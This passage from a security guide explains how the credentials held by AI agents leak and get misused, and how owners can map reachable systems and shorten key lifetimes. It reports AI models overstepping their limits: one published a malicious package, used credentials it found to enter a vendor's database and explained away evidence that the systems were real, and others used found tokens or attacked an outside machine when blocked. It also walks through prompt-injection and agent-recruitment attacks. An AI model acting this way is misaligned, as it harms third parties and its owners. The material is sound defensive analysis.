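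The 73.5% is a share of the vulnerabilities in careless skills, and one skill can have many. Including the problems in malicious skills lowers it to 59%. Chen and colleagues state that 466 of the 520 skills leak credentials during normal execution, but they classify 237 skills as leaking under attack and in at most one of the three ordinary runs. These two claims are hard to reconcile. None of these figures measures how many real keys attackers stole or how many people had installed the skills.

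To use a malicious skill, an attacker has to control the skill and persuade someone to install it. One such skill was described as a weather forecast tool, but its code read the user's credential file and sent the contents to the attacker. Scanning the code alone is not enough, because in 76.3% of the leaking skills the exposure arose from the written instructions and the code together. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to pass a key to a function that forwards it elsewhere.

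Chen and colleagues recommend that agent software remove anything that looks like a credential from a script's output before the model receives it. This would catch keys with a recognisable format but could miss an ordinary database password, which may look like any other word. They reported the leaking skills to the marketplace, which removed all 83 malicious ones. Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases where a key was written directly into a skill. But more than 50 independent copies of the affected projects still contained the deleted keys, so the owner of a published key has to revoke it as well as delete it.

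### A poisoned package and the gateway that holds the keys

An agent also depends on software packages, which run on the same machine and can usually read the same environment variables. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source package that lets a program call models from many providers through one interface. A company can also run it as a gateway, a server that stores the providers' keys and forwards requests from all the company's agents.

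In March 2026, attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM that collected credentials from the computers that installed them. The attackers needed the ability to publish under the project's name, and the victims assumed that a new version from the usual source came from the project's maintainers. The attack didn't require fooling a model or making an agent do anything unusual, so neither a filter for hostile prompts nor a model that resisted every injection would have prevented it.

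If the invented shop had installed such a release in its support agent, the code could have read the database password and the payment key from the agent's environment variables, even though neither is used to call a model.

A gateway is a more valuable target than a single agent because it holds keys that would otherwise be spread out. Suppose a company has 20 agents that use models from four providers. If each agent has its own key for one provider, an attacker who breaks into one agent gets one key, while an attacker who breaks into a gateway gets the keys for all four providers and can run up charges on every account. To cut off the attacker, the company has to replace all four keys at once, which may stop all 20 agents.

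A gateway can still be a good idea, because it can keep the providers' keys away from the agents, and one server is easier to guard than 20 agents. But the owner should protect it as carefully as all the systems it gives access to, and keep unrelated keys, such as the payment key, off the same machine. It also helps to follow Microsoft's advice on workflows, which is to use a separate key for each environment and workflow and to set up an alert at the provider for changes in a key's use. With separate keys, a thief who steals every key from a gateway that serves only the company's test systems can't use them on the live ones.

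### Keys that an agent comes across

An agent can also misuse a key that nobody gave it, even without an attacker. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 with a security exercise in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computer. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

During the exercise, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security vendor whose scanner checks new packages. The scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database, according to Anthropic's assessment of 9 September. Nobody had given the model those credentials or named the vendor as a target.

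PyPI removed the package within about an hour, so anyone who waits a day before installing new releases would have avoided it. The same delay helps against any poisoned package that somebody notices quickly.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, treated the incident mainly as an operational failure in which the model had believed that everything it reached was part of the exercise. The September assessment instead found that the model had explained away evidence that the systems were real, which it classed as biased reasoning, and had pursued the task recklessly. Other copies of the model, looking at each tool result on its own, judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems, while the model had clearly recognised about 1% as real during the exercise.

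Both explanations matter to an agent's owner. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incident, but isolation failed and the model's behaviour did not compensate for it.

The case also differs from a shop's customer service because the model's task was to attack a computer, and Anthropic had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards its released models have. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

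The same behavior seems to occur outside security exercises. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file that a local government's online map sends to every browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. In the other, while a company researcher was using the model, it took a token that a state agency's dashboard gives to any visitor and used it to query the database without paying. Anthropic rated these cases as much less serious, but in both, the model acted as if it was allowed to use any key that worked. An owner who assumes that an agent will use only the keys assigned to it is relying on the model to distinguish those from other working keys it finds.

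Written instructions help less than an owner might expect. Anthropic re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 exercise with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its input, but only 40% of the time when three more turns of its own activity followed the reminder. A line in the shop's instructions about which keys to use could become less effective in the same way during a long task.

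In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. They acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures are weak evidence of how they would treat real systems.

Agents are more likely to look for another way when the approved one is blocked. In a January 2026 exercise, a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and could no longer complete the task. It tried to quit eight times and couldn't. It then attacked an outside company's machine, found a password in a file there and used it to gain administrator access, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*.

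Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside testers that address several of these failures. Testers should keep API keys outside the test environment and confirm that the task is possible before they start. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false. A monitor should end any run that goes outside its scope.

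Suppose the invented shop's payment service is down and the agent can't issue a refund. If the agent has a tool for reading files, it might find the old deployment token and use it to publish a change to the shop's refund code. The shop should delete that token and also give the agent a way to stop and pass the ticket to a member of staff.

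## Map what an attacker can reach through one agent

An inventory shows which systems an agent's keys open, but not what those systems contain, which may include more keys. The invented shop's support agent holds five keys to five systems, but an attacker who takes over the agent can get into 18. A map of the links between keys and systems shows how the attacker reaches the other 13 and how the shop can block access to them.

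### How to draw the map

The map shows every identity, key and system as a point. An identity is anyone or anything that can sign in, such as an employee, a service account or an agent. Arrows connect the points. A "can use" arrow runs from an identity to a key, and from the key to the system it opens. A "can read a key stored in" arrow runs to a system where someone who gets in will find more keys, for example in an old chat message. A "can issue a new key for" arrow marks the power to create new access, such as an administrator's power to add a key to a colleague's account.

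To find everything an attacker can reach through an agent, a team can list the systems that the agent's own keys open, and then keep adding any system that opens with a key stored in, or issued from, a system already on the list, until a round adds nothing new. Mathematicians call this reachability in a directed graph. A program can work it out for thousands of keys, but a small company can do it on paper.

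A developer at the lamp shop once pasted a key to the shop's cloud storage into the team chat to help a colleague. The deployment platform, which publishes the shop's code, holds keys to twelve other services that the code uses, such as the one that sends order confirmations. In this example, the cloud storage and the twelve services hold no other keys.

| Round | What the attacker uses | Systems added | Total |
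|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's five keys | Helpdesk, database, payment service, team chat, deployment platform | 5 |
| 2 | The key in the chat history | Cloud storage | 6 |
| 2 | The keys on the deployment platform | Twelve other services | 18 |
| 3 | Nothing new | None | 18 |

The shop can then try out changes on the map before making them.

| Change | Systems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
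| Remove the storage key from the chat | 17 |
| Delete the deployment token | 5 |
| Do both | 4 |

The unused deployment token accounts for 13 of the 18 systems, so deleting it is the best first step. Deleting the chat message that contains the storage key only removes an arrow from the agent's map, and anyone who has already copied the key still has it. The shop should also revoke that key and give a new one to whichever program needs it. Limiting the agent's chat token to posting would also stop the agent from reading keys that people paste into the chat later.

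The count treats all systems as equal, but an attacker can do more damage in some than in others. The shop has put most of its systems out of reach, but the four that remain include the customer database and the payment service, so it may not have prevented most of the possible damage. The count is useful for comparing versions of the same set-up, but much less useful for judging whether one company is safer than another. The map should also include the worst thing an attacker could do in each system.

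### Arrows that are easy to miss

Anyone who can change a program can use every key the program runs with. The deployment token's settings, for example, mention only publishing code, not reading keys. But the code an attacker publishes with the token will run with the platform's keys and can send them anywhere.

HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes an attack that used this kind of link. Researchers at the security company Sysdig watched the attacker find Amazon cloud keys in a public storage folder. The keys belonged to a user who had limited permissions but could change a small program already running in the account. The attacker had a language model write new code for the program, and the altered program created an administrator's key. This took less than ten minutes, and the attacker then moved through 19 identities.

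*UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (The Hacker News, 2026), which draws on a Google report, describes a longer chain. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of nx, a package that programmers use. At one company, an employee's code editor installed one of these versions, which used an AI tool already on the computer to look for secrets and stole the employee's GitHub token. Two days later, a group that Google calls UNC6426 used the token to explore the company's GitHub account and extracted a service account's credentials from the build system. That service account could obtain temporary keys for a role in the company's Amazon cloud, and the role could create other roles. The group created one with full administrator rights less than 72 hours after the theft, then copied files and destroyed production systems.

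The keys for the first Amazon role were short-lived, but the attackers needed them only long enough to create a role of their own. An arrow marked "can issue a new key for" therefore matters even when the key at its start expires within an hour.

An attacker can also use a stolen credential to create new ones that still work after the stolen one is revoked. In October 2026, the security company Huntress saw an application in one organisation's Microsoft account add itself to the top administrator role, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The attackers, who had got in with a stolen credential, also planted new secrets set to expire in 2028.

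Attackers can find keys in storage built to protect them as well as in places where people left them carelessly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* describes an intrusion that the security company Sygnia investigated, in which a lone attacker started with one Amazon access key and searched for more in stored files, application databases and two Amazon services designed for keeping secrets. A secrets vault is a good place for keys, but it still belongs on the map, with an arrow from every identity that can read from it.

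An attacker who can read email may also be able to get into other accounts. If someone at the lamp shop used the support address to register with another service, anyone who can read the tickets can request a password reset from that service and open the link. The example assumes that nobody did this, but a real owner would have to check.

In these four intrusions, the attackers used AI to work faster and followed ordinary links that the victims could have found first. Attackers are now doing a version of this mapping themselves. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that Amazon uncovered in autumn 2026, in which operators told their agents to grade every stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source security testing tool. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting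 tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw attackers use the same tool to go from searching GitHub for keys to stealing data in five minutes. An owner who starts mapping only after a theft will probably finish too late.

### The escalation rule

So far the map starts from the agent, but what an outsider gains by steering it also depends on the outsider's own permissions. In the worst case, they can do everything they could already do, everything the agent can do, and anything the two sets of permissions make possible together. For example, a lamp shop customer can read mail at their own address, and the agent can read the database. Neither permission is alarming by itself, but together they are enough to export customer records.

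Anyone who can email the lamp shop may be able to steer its agent. So before giving the agent another key, the shop can ask whether it would let a stranger hold that key with only the limits that ordinary code enforces, such as a cap on refunds. A delegated token, which lets the agent do only what the customer it is serving may do, would remove most of what a stranger could gain.

An outsider can often reach less than the worst case. Suppose none of the support agent's tools can read files, so a customer who sends emails can't get the old deployment token. That customer can still reach five systems. Four are the systems the agent's tools use. The fifth is cloud storage, because the customer could get the agent to copy the storage key from the chat into a reply, then use the key from anywhere. Someone who breaks into the agent's server, or gets a poisoned package to run there, can read the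 token and reach all 18 systems.

An owner should plan around the larger number until someone has tested every tool, because one tool may expose keys that the others can't, as in Microsoft's lab test.

An attacker may also start from a vendor that stores the company's tokens, as happened to customers of the Drift sales chatbot in 2025.

### When every hop is a permitted call

An intruder moving through a network usually does something that the network's owner tried to prevent. Companies divide their networks into zones to block connections between machines that have no reason to communicate, and they watch sign-ins to notice when a stolen password is used from an unfamiliar place.

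An attacker can move through an agent using only the access it already has. If a swindler's email persuades the lamp shop's agent to look up a stranger's order and pay a refund, the shop's server connects to the database and the payment service just as it does for every other ticket. The keys are genuine, and the agent is allowed to make both calls. A firewall between the helpdesk and the payment service would not help, because the agent has a legitimate connection to each.

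In *AI agents as attack pivots*, security consultant Schneider (2026) calls this agent-mediated lateral movement and considers it a third class, alongside movement through networks and with stolen identities. Schneider describes the agent as a "trust bridge" between a place where outsiders can write and a system that was never meant to take instructions from there. Although the agent uses credentials, Schneider distinguishes this from identity abuse because stealing a credential is different from steering the agent that holds it.

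An attacker who controls one agent may be able to reach credentials used by other processes. Cline is an AI coding assistant whose developers used an agent to sort incoming bug reports. In February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in the title of a bug report could make that agent run a command. The command planted files in a cache that Cline's release process later used, and those files could steal the token for publishing new versions. Eight days after Khan published the finding, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release a version of Cline that installed an unauthorised package on users' computers. The developers replaced that version about eight hours later.

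In Khan's chain, the attacker's first hops go through the agent and the last is the theft of a key. Schneider thinks the real attacker very likely followed the same route, but the public advisory confirms only the stolen token and the unauthorised release. The lamp shop's customer likewise steers the agent to reach the storage key, then no longer needs the agent. The map covers both movement through the agent and direct use of a stolen key, because an owner who prepared for only one would miss part of the path. It applies whether the agent's part is a new class of attack or another case of Hardy's confused deputy.

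Because an attacker can get in through ordinary text, the map should also show where each agent reads text. Schneider recommends identifying which systems each agent connects, and where it reads from an untrusted source and writes to a privileged system. The untrusted sources may be fields that people don't think of as messages. Researchers at Orca Security demonstrated attacks through the labels on cloud machines, which a security agent read, and proposed another through the comment field on an online order, which a customer service agent would read. The lamp shop should mark order comments and customer names on its map, as well as emails, because its agent sees all of them when it looks up an order.

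### When one agent recruits another

If a company has several agents, its map also needs a "can ask" arrow from each agent to any other that will act on its requests. Without these arrows, an agent with harmless tools looks harmless on the map even if it can get another agent to do damage.

Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, tested this on ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. ServiceNow's AI product, Now Assist, lets agents find one another and share a job that one can't finish alone. AppOmni describes a test with two agents that only an administrator could use. One read support tickets and sorted them into categories, and the other could read, create and change records.

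Costello created a user who could write tickets but not read anybody else's. As that user, he filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. When the administrator later asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, it got the second agent to open a ticket that the user was not allowed to see and copy its contents into the user's own ticket, where the user read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was turned on throughout.

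The attack depended on the attacker's permissions as well as the agents', as the escalation rule predicts. The agents could read the secret ticket, and the attacker could read the ticket they copied its contents into.

By default, a Now Assist agent runs with the privileges of whoever started the conversation, not those of whoever wrote the text it reads. The second agent could do more than the first because it had more tools, but its permission to use them on the secret ticket came from the administrator. An owner should therefore map this kind of agent once for each type of user who can start it, and pay most attention to what it can reach when an administrator does.

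Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow confirmed to him that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. Three conditions, all true by default, made the behaviour possible: the chosen language model supported discovery, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and each published agent was visible to the others. Customers could change the grouping and the visibility, but those who had never heard of the feature would have had no reason to. AppOmni found that many administrators did not know about the components that connect the agents.

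AppOmni advises customers to put agents in separate teams by task, so that an agent that reads outsiders' text cannot call on one that changes records. It also advises running powerful tools in supervised mode, where a person approves each action, and not enabling a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the recommended settings are part of ServiceNow and don't require that product.

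Suppose the lamp shop, after its clean-up, adds a bookkeeping agent with keys to the bank and the accounting software, and lets the support agent send it questions about refunds. The support agent can now reach six systems instead of four, without any new keys. If the bookkeeping agent accepts only a fixed request, such as whether a given refund has gone through, the support agent can get an answer but can't reach the bank. Ordinary code has to enforce that restriction, because the bookkeeping agent can be manipulated as easily as the support agent.

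### A flaw, and an approval that the attacker gave

Costello's second finding, which AppOmni published in January 2026, was a genuine flaw. ServiceNow lets outside chat programs pass messages to its own chatbot. Each connection needs a secret with which the program proves its identity, and a way to match the person typing to a ServiceNow account. AppOmni found that the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents came with the same secret for every customer and matched people to accounts by email address alone. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could send messages as that administrator.

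By themselves, these two mistakes did limited harm. An attacker could write to a company's support staff under a false name, but the replies went to an address the attacker did not control. The agents made the problem much worse. Costello found an internal route that could start any active agent, including one the customer had never made available in a chat. Every installation also came with a ready-made agent that could create records in any table. In his test, an attacker with no account had that agent create a user and make it an administrator, then reset the user's password and signed in.

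The record-creating tool ran in supervised mode, which AppOmni had recommended in its first report, so the agent asked for approval. The attacker could not see the request, but could wait about ten seconds, assume it had arrived and send a second message telling the agent to proceed. Approval protects against an outsider who plants text in a ticket, because the real administrator sees the odd request, but not against an attacker who is impersonating the person whose approval the agent needs. To stop an impostor, the approval has to come through a channel that the impostor can't use, such as a fresh login with a second factor.

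AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Within a week, ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the powerful agent. Customers who run the software on their own servers had to install the update themselves. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) lists the affected versions. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reported that no attackers were known to have used the flaw.

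| | First finding (2025) | Second finding (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Agents recruited one another on the strength of text in a ticket | One secret for all customers, and sign-in by email address alone |
| Did the attacker need an account? | Yes, one that could file tickets | No |
| ServiceNow's position | Intended behaviour | A vulnerability |
| Who had to act | Each customer, by changing settings | ServiceNow, and customers who run their own servers |

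The fix did not remove all the risk for customers, because they can build similar agents and connections of their own. AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor before a chat user is matched to an account, reviewing each new agent before it goes live, and switching off agents that nobody uses. ServiceNow flags agents unused for more than 90 days. An idle agent belongs on the map as long as something can start it, just as the lamp shop's idle deployment token belonged there.

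### What 36 attacks can tell an owner

Costello's tests concern one product. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, collected 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, covering assistants from several companies. They argue that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malicious software, which they call promptware, and they divide an attack into seven stages:

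1. The attacker gets instructions into the model's input.
2. The instructions overcome the model's refusals.
3. They make the model look around for data and tools.
4. They survive into later sessions.
5. The attacker sends new orders.
6. The attack spreads to other agents, users or systems.
7. It does its damage.

At least 21 of the 36 attacks went through four or more stages, according to the paper's abstract, though the count from the paper's table of cases is 22. None went through more than five. Lateral movement, the sixth stage, occurs in 11 of the 36. Eight of those 11 are among the 21 cases from 2025 and January 2026, a different group from the 21 in the abstract.

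An attack with "four or more stages" is often less elaborate than it sounds. Every attack in the table has an entry and a result, and all but three also overcome some refusal or control, so most have at least three stages. The fourth is usually persistence, which Brodt and colleagues count whenever the instructions sit in an email or document that the assistant might retrieve again. Half of the 22 involve no lateral movement. The second stage, which the paper calls privilege escalation, is persuading a model to do something it would otherwise refuse, and an attacker can do that without gaining any new permissions.

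The paper presents the growth in lateral movement as a trend, from 0 of 3 cases in 2023 to 3 of 12 in 2024 and 8 of 21 after that. But Brodt and colleagues chose cases they considered prominent, and attacks that go further than earlier ones are more likely to become prominent. The numbers are also so small that two more cases with lateral movement among the 12 from 2024 would have given that year a higher share than the later period. Many of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, who wanted to show how far an attack could go, whereas criminals can stop once they reach something worth stealing.

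So an owner cannot use the sample to estimate how likely an attack is to spread, or whether such spread is becoming more common, but a single working demonstration is enough to show that a route exists. Few of the routes in the table depend on finding a key. In one, an email assistant copied the attacker's instructions into its outgoing messages, where other people's assistants read them. In others, the instructions travelled through a calendar invitation, a code repository or a ticket that one application wrote and another read.

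An owner can check the map against these routes. After its clean-up, the lamp shop's agent can still post in the team chat, which no longer contains any keys. If a manager uses an assistant that summarises the chat every morning, instructions in a customer's email could pass through the support agent and the chat to the manager's assistant, which could act on them with whatever keys it holds. The shop should include this route on its map.

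## Choose how long a key lives and who can use it

The owner can often decide how long each key would keep working for an attacker, and whether a copy would work on the attacker's own computer. A map of where an attacker could go from one agent doesn't show either of these things.

In November 2026, an intruder used an old key to break into Barracuda, a security company. Kjoelen (2026) explains in *Forty-four hours* that Barracuda had given the key to an AI vendor for a project and did not cancel it when the work ended. In October somebody broke into the vendor's development environment and apparently found the key there. The intruder first used it on 1 November and within minutes was reading other secrets stored in Barracuda's cloud. With those, the intruder reached a data analytics system, then a token for the company's source code, then the clusters of machines that run its software, accessing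 about ten cloud accounts in less than two days. If the key had expired when the project ended, the vendor's copy would have been useless.

### Why thieves want long-lived keys

Copying a key leaves the original in place, so the owner won't notice anything missing. The copy works from any computer, unless the issuer accepts the key only from certain network addresses. Even then, an attacker with access to the owner's servers can send requests from there.

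A key also gets its holder past multi-factor login, as customers of the software company ConnectWise found in October 2026. ConnectWise sells a backup service for Microsoft 365. An administrator at each customer approves broad access once, and the service then signs in with its own credential, which works at every organisation that has approved the service. Attackers stole that credential and used it to get into the accounts of at least 162 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). Justin Kohler of the security company SpecterOps told Infosecurity Magazine that multi-factor login didn't apply to the application's sign-in (*ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*). ConnectWise cancelled the credential but had not explained how the attackers stole it when iTnews published *Stolen ConnectWise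 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants*.

Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group that was also trying to guess passwords that week. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports more than 151,000 failed logins against 327 accounts at eight organisations, without one success. The stolen credential needed no guessing, and Huntress dates its use to a period of under two and a half hours on 15 October. (Microsoft's larger figure of 2,250 organisations counts attempted sign-ins, most of which failed.)

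Thieves can also sell keys. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, Google found more than 23,800 secrets on an attacker's exposed server, along with a dashboard for sorting and checking them. Google also found that the average advertised price of an AI service account more than doubled during 2026. A key that expires in 15 minutes is hard to sell because, unlike a long-lived key, it probably won't still work when the buyer receives it.

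Some buyers want AI keys to attack other people at the key owner's expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* describes MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool for sale on a criminal forum, which charges its use of AI models to stolen keys that the buyer pastes in. The bill can be large. An attacker found an exposed agent dashboard at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and got the agent to reveal the key for its model provider. The attacker used the key for about three weeks, spending credits that METR valued at about $600,000.

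Misuse of a working key looks much like normal use. Because the sign-in succeeds, it doesn't trigger alarms that count failed logins, as Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* points out. There can still be signs of misuse. In the ConnectWise case, the attackers signed in from a hosting company's address, although the backup service normally runs in Microsoft's cloud, and they moved from customer to customer every few seconds. Defenders can spot these signs only if they monitor where a key's requests come from and how fast they arrive.

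Keys that never expire also pile up. More than 64% of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when the company retested them in January 2026. In June 2026, according to TechNadu's *Klue Supply Chain Breach*, attackers broke into Klue, whose software connects to its customers' sales systems. They used a credential that Klue had created for an integration it later abandoned. The credential had long been unused, but nobody had disabled it.

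### How quickly attackers use a stolen key

In the fastest well-documented case, attackers stole keys that had been planted as bait. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the security blogger hrbrmstr, describes decoy servers whose files seemed to contain Amazon cloud keys. The keys were honeytokens, fake credentials that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of keys and within ten seconds began trying them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels did the same with another planted key, again after ten seconds.

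Amazon refused all these requests because the planted keys had no permission to run anything. The thief had asked for one of Amazon's cheapest models, which suggests they were testing whether the keys worked. Both thefts followed the same steps and may be the work of one operator, so they show how fast a thief can act but not what speed is typical.

Much of the other evidence comes from attacks with ARTEX, the security testing tool behind the campaign that Amazon uncovered. Somebody using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026. The operator sets a goal in plain language, and a planning agent divides it into short tasks. Worker agents carry these out with common hacking tools and add what they find to a shared map of the target, which the planning agent uses to choose the next task. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that an attacker had used ARTEX to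 breach a South Korean finance company. The author then closed the source code, but by then GitHub users had copied it more than 12,000 times, according to Help Net Security.

ARTEX can find keys without a secrets scanner. GitGuardian's researchers gave a version without one a simulated code repository containing nine hidden credentials. The agent found eight of them in every run where it investigated. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions did not mention credentials, and it recovered a key that had been deleted in the next commit. The model refused to use the keys, so the test covers only the search.

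In a five-minute theft that Microsoft observed, an AI agent searched GitHub, found a leaked application secret and signed in with it as a service principal. Its first requests to a key vault, a service for storing secrets, failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but it had corrected them about 28 seconds later. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) says that five minutes was the time in one observed case, not an average. Help Net Security says the theft was part of an ARTEX campaign, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. The choice of a key's lifetime doesn't depend on which tool was used.

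Google's investigators traced a larger operation to an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud. In under six hours, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents to plan, build and run a campaign that compromised thousands of other parties' credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the traffic came from the first organisation's own addresses.

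These times measure different things.

| From | To | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a planted key | First attempt to use it | 10 seconds | Two thefts |
| Start of a GitHub search | Start of data theft from a key vault | 5 minutes | One intrusion |
| Compromise of an account | Deep access to the system | 15 minutes | One intrusion, reported by Google |
| First targeting of an organisation | Privileged access | Under 3 hours | Some of Storm-0940's intrusions |
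| Start of planning | Thousands of stolen credentials | Under 6 hours | One campaign |

Only the first row gives the time between theft and use. In Microsoft's case, the secret may have been public for years before the agent searched for it.

Defenders observed or reconstructed all five times, but some of the best-known figures about the scale of these attacks come from the attackers' own records. Amazon's CJ Moses reports that from 3 October to 5 November 2026, ARTEX agents sent requests containing their working memory to decoy servers that Amazon had made to look like AI services. The main campaign stole keys from AI applications exposed to the internet, checked that the keys worked and pooled them to pay for the models that looked for more. The records name hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned, according to Cybernews, that the agents did not necessarily breach all of them. Google's figure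 of 23,800 secrets also describes an attacker's collection, and some of those secrets may not have worked. The weakest figure comes from an advertisement in which the seller of MONST3R-AI claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight, the company that found the advertisement, could not verify the claim.

Counts of targets can mislead in the same way. CrowdStrike says a China-linked group aimed ARTEX at more than 200 organisations in 11 days, but CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine. ARTEX can also cause a break-in by accident. In November the software company WorkOS said a researcher's ARTEX agent had escaped from a test and got into one of WorkOS's internal sales applications.

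According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework*, Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX. By default, the tool also sends bursts of requests and rapid retries that stand out in logs. However, owners now have less time to respond.

### What a 15-minute token prevents

Suppose a thief copies a token that lasts 15 minutes, at a time unrelated to when the server issued it. The time left on the token is then equally likely to be anything from zero to 15 minutes. If the thief waits *d* minutes before using it, the token will have expired if it had less than *d* minutes left. The chance of that is *d*/15, for any wait up to 15 minutes.

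After ten seconds, the chance is 10/900, or about 1%. After five minutes it is 5/15, or 33%. Other lifetimes work the same way.

| Token's lifetime | Chance it has expired after 10 seconds | Chance it has expired after 5 minutes | Longest possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3% | 100% | 5 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 1.1% | 33% | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 0.3% | 8.3% | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 0.01% | 0.3% | 24 hours |

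The owner's real odds may be worse. Microsoft's five minutes include the search, so the delay between finding the secret and using it was shorter. The planted Amazon keys were also temporary credentials, which the decoy servers created at the moment of theft, so a real temporary key would have been ten seconds old when the thief tried it and would have worked.

So a short life seldom stops a fast thief from using a token once, but it limits how long the misuse can last. After a delay of *d* minutes, the thief gets a live token with probability (15 − *d*)/15, and that token has (15 − *d*)/2 minutes left on average. Multiplying the two gives the average length of misuse, (15 − *d*)²/30 minutes, which is about 7.3 minutes for a delay of ten seconds and 3.3 minutes for a delay of five minutes.

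In the invented lamp shop, where misuse goes unnoticed for 21 days, a thief can use a static key that whole time, which is 2,016 times as long as the 15-minute token could last. METR's attacker also had about three weeks. Spread evenly over 21 days, $600,000 comes to about $300 every 15 minutes, although a thief could spend faster.

Some damage takes only minutes. If a thief can copy 1,000 of the shop's customer records a second, copying all 200,000 takes 200 seconds. With a ten-second delay, the thief needs a token with at least 210 seconds left, and 77% of 15-minute tokens stolen at a random moment have that much. The short life stops the thief from reading next week's orders, but it usually doesn't protect the customer list, so a narrower scope would help more there.

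Short lifetimes work much better against leaked keys that go unnoticed for a while before an attacker finds them. A 15-minute token left in a log file, an old chat message or a code repository's history has almost always expired by the time an attacker reads it. The secrets from 2022 that still worked in 2026 were dangerous only because nothing had made them expire. For an owner whose keys tend to leak through carelessness, this may be the best reason to shorten key lifetimes.

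### What can replace a static key

The smallest change is to keep the static key but replace it on a schedule, which security teams call rotation. If the key is replaced every 90 days, a thief who steals it at a random moment has 45 days left on average, and a 77% chance of being able to use it for the full 21 days that misuse went unnoticed at the lamp shop. Monthly replacement lowers that chance to 30%. Even nightly replacement is slow compared with the thieves hrbrmstr watched, since a key that leaks at nine in the morning still works for most of the day. But rotation does disable copies the owner has forgotten, such as the one Barracuda's vendor kept.

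Rotating a key can cause an outage, because the new key has to reach every program that uses it. If a service allows two valid keys at once, the owner can move each program to the new key before deleting the old one. A script can do this more reliably than a person who has to remember it every month.

A key that is known to be stolen needs to be replaced immediately, whatever the schedule. In May 2026, attackers used secrets stolen from Microsoft's automated GitHub workflows to publish malicious packages. Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets, and the same attackers seem to have used them again to compromise 73 of its repositories, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*.

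A stricter option is to use short-lived tokens. The agent's software requests a new token from an issuer every few minutes or hours, and old ones expire without anyone having to act. The drawback is that the agent depends on the issuer. A five-minute outage at the issuer will stop an agent that uses five-minute tokens, but usually not one that uses one-hour tokens. An owner who worries about uptime, as many of Delinea's respondents did, can reasonably accept an hour for a harmless key and insist on minutes for a dangerous one. Some services don't offer short-lived tokens.

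The software has to prove its identity to the issuer to get each token. If it does so with a secret stored in a file, a thief can steal that secret instead of a token and request as many tokens as he likes.

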